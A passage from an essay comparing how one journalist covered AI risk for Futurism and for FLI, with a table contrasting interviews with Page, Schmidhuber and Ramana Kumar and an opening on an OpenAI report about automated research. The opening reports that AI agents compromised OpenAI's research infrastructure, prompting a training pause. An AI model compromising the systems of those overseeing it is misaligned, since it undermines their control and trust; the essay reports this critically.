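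OpenAI says in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), that its staff still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale or deploy a system. This arrangement is close to the approved changes that Ramana Kumar rejected, and his first objection still applies. OpenAI concedes that more capable systems can be harder to monitor, and that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. It had paused some training in July after agents compromised its research infrastructure.

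OpenAI also hopes that automated researchers will work on safety, in which case machines would do part of the reasoning, as he wanted. Gödel's theorem does not apply directly to such systems, because they don't have to prove anything about their successors before helping to build them. But people would still need some reason to trust a system's judgment of a successor much like itself.

### The interviews side by side

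The Page interview is best compared with the governance article, since both are about AI policy. Its byline was in doubt, but Futurism credits Creighton in a list of its OpenAI stories, so she almost certainly wrote it. The Schmidhuber interview, whose writer is still unknown, is best compared with the Ramana Kumar articles, since they are all about machines that surpass people.

| | Page, Futurism, March 2018 | Governance, FLI, August 2018 | Schmidhuber, Futurism, February 2018 | Ramana Kumar, FLI, March 2019 |
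|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "True" AI is coming and "we aren't ready for it" | AI will disrupt nearly every sector, but early policy work "looks promising" | The singularity is probably very near | Today's AI is narrow, even when it wins at Go |
| Danger | Loss of control and the "death of humanity" | Threats from advanced AI, mostly unspecified | None | Changes to a system that nobody can predict |
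| Mechanism | Choices now that people cannot undo later | Rival interests, in outline | Cheaper computing, as a cause of progress and not of harm | A system that must trust its successor's reasoning |
| Remedy | More people thinking about the problem | More researchers and more funding | None | Formal proof, still incomplete |
| Tone | Alarmed, with a joke at the end | Hopeful until a grave final quotation | Delighted | Patient and technical |

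The two policy articles report similar facts in different tones. Page could not say what his job involved in practice, and Leung had no recommendations to make. The Futurism article describes this as having "little clue what they're doing", while at FLI Creighton writes that the team needs "further foundational analysis", which is a much fairer description.

However, Creighton ends the governance article with an alarming line from Bostrom, that superintelligence is probably "the last challenge we will ever face", after saying almost nothing about how it would do harm. The Page interview is a little more specific, since Page said what kind of mistake he was looking for.

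The other pair differs much more. The Schmidhuber interview in Futurism gives a date but doesn't describe a danger, while the Ramana Kumar articles describe a danger, its mechanism and an unfinished remedy, without giving a date. Much of this difference must be due to the men themselves. Schmidhuber was not worried about machines surpassing people, and Ramana Kumar's job was to study what could go wrong, so almost any reporter would have written different stories about them.

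The comparison can't show whether the outlet made the difference, because the interviewee and date also changed, and in the second pair the writer may have changed too. The FLI articles are also much longer, which leaves more room to explain a mechanism. Two other articles don't fit a simple contrast between the outlets. Futurism's Conitzer article explains a method and its main weakness, and Creighton's Selman article for FLI overstates a forecast. A better test would be to compare two interviews Creighton did with the same researcher, one for each outlet, at about the same time, but no such pair is known.
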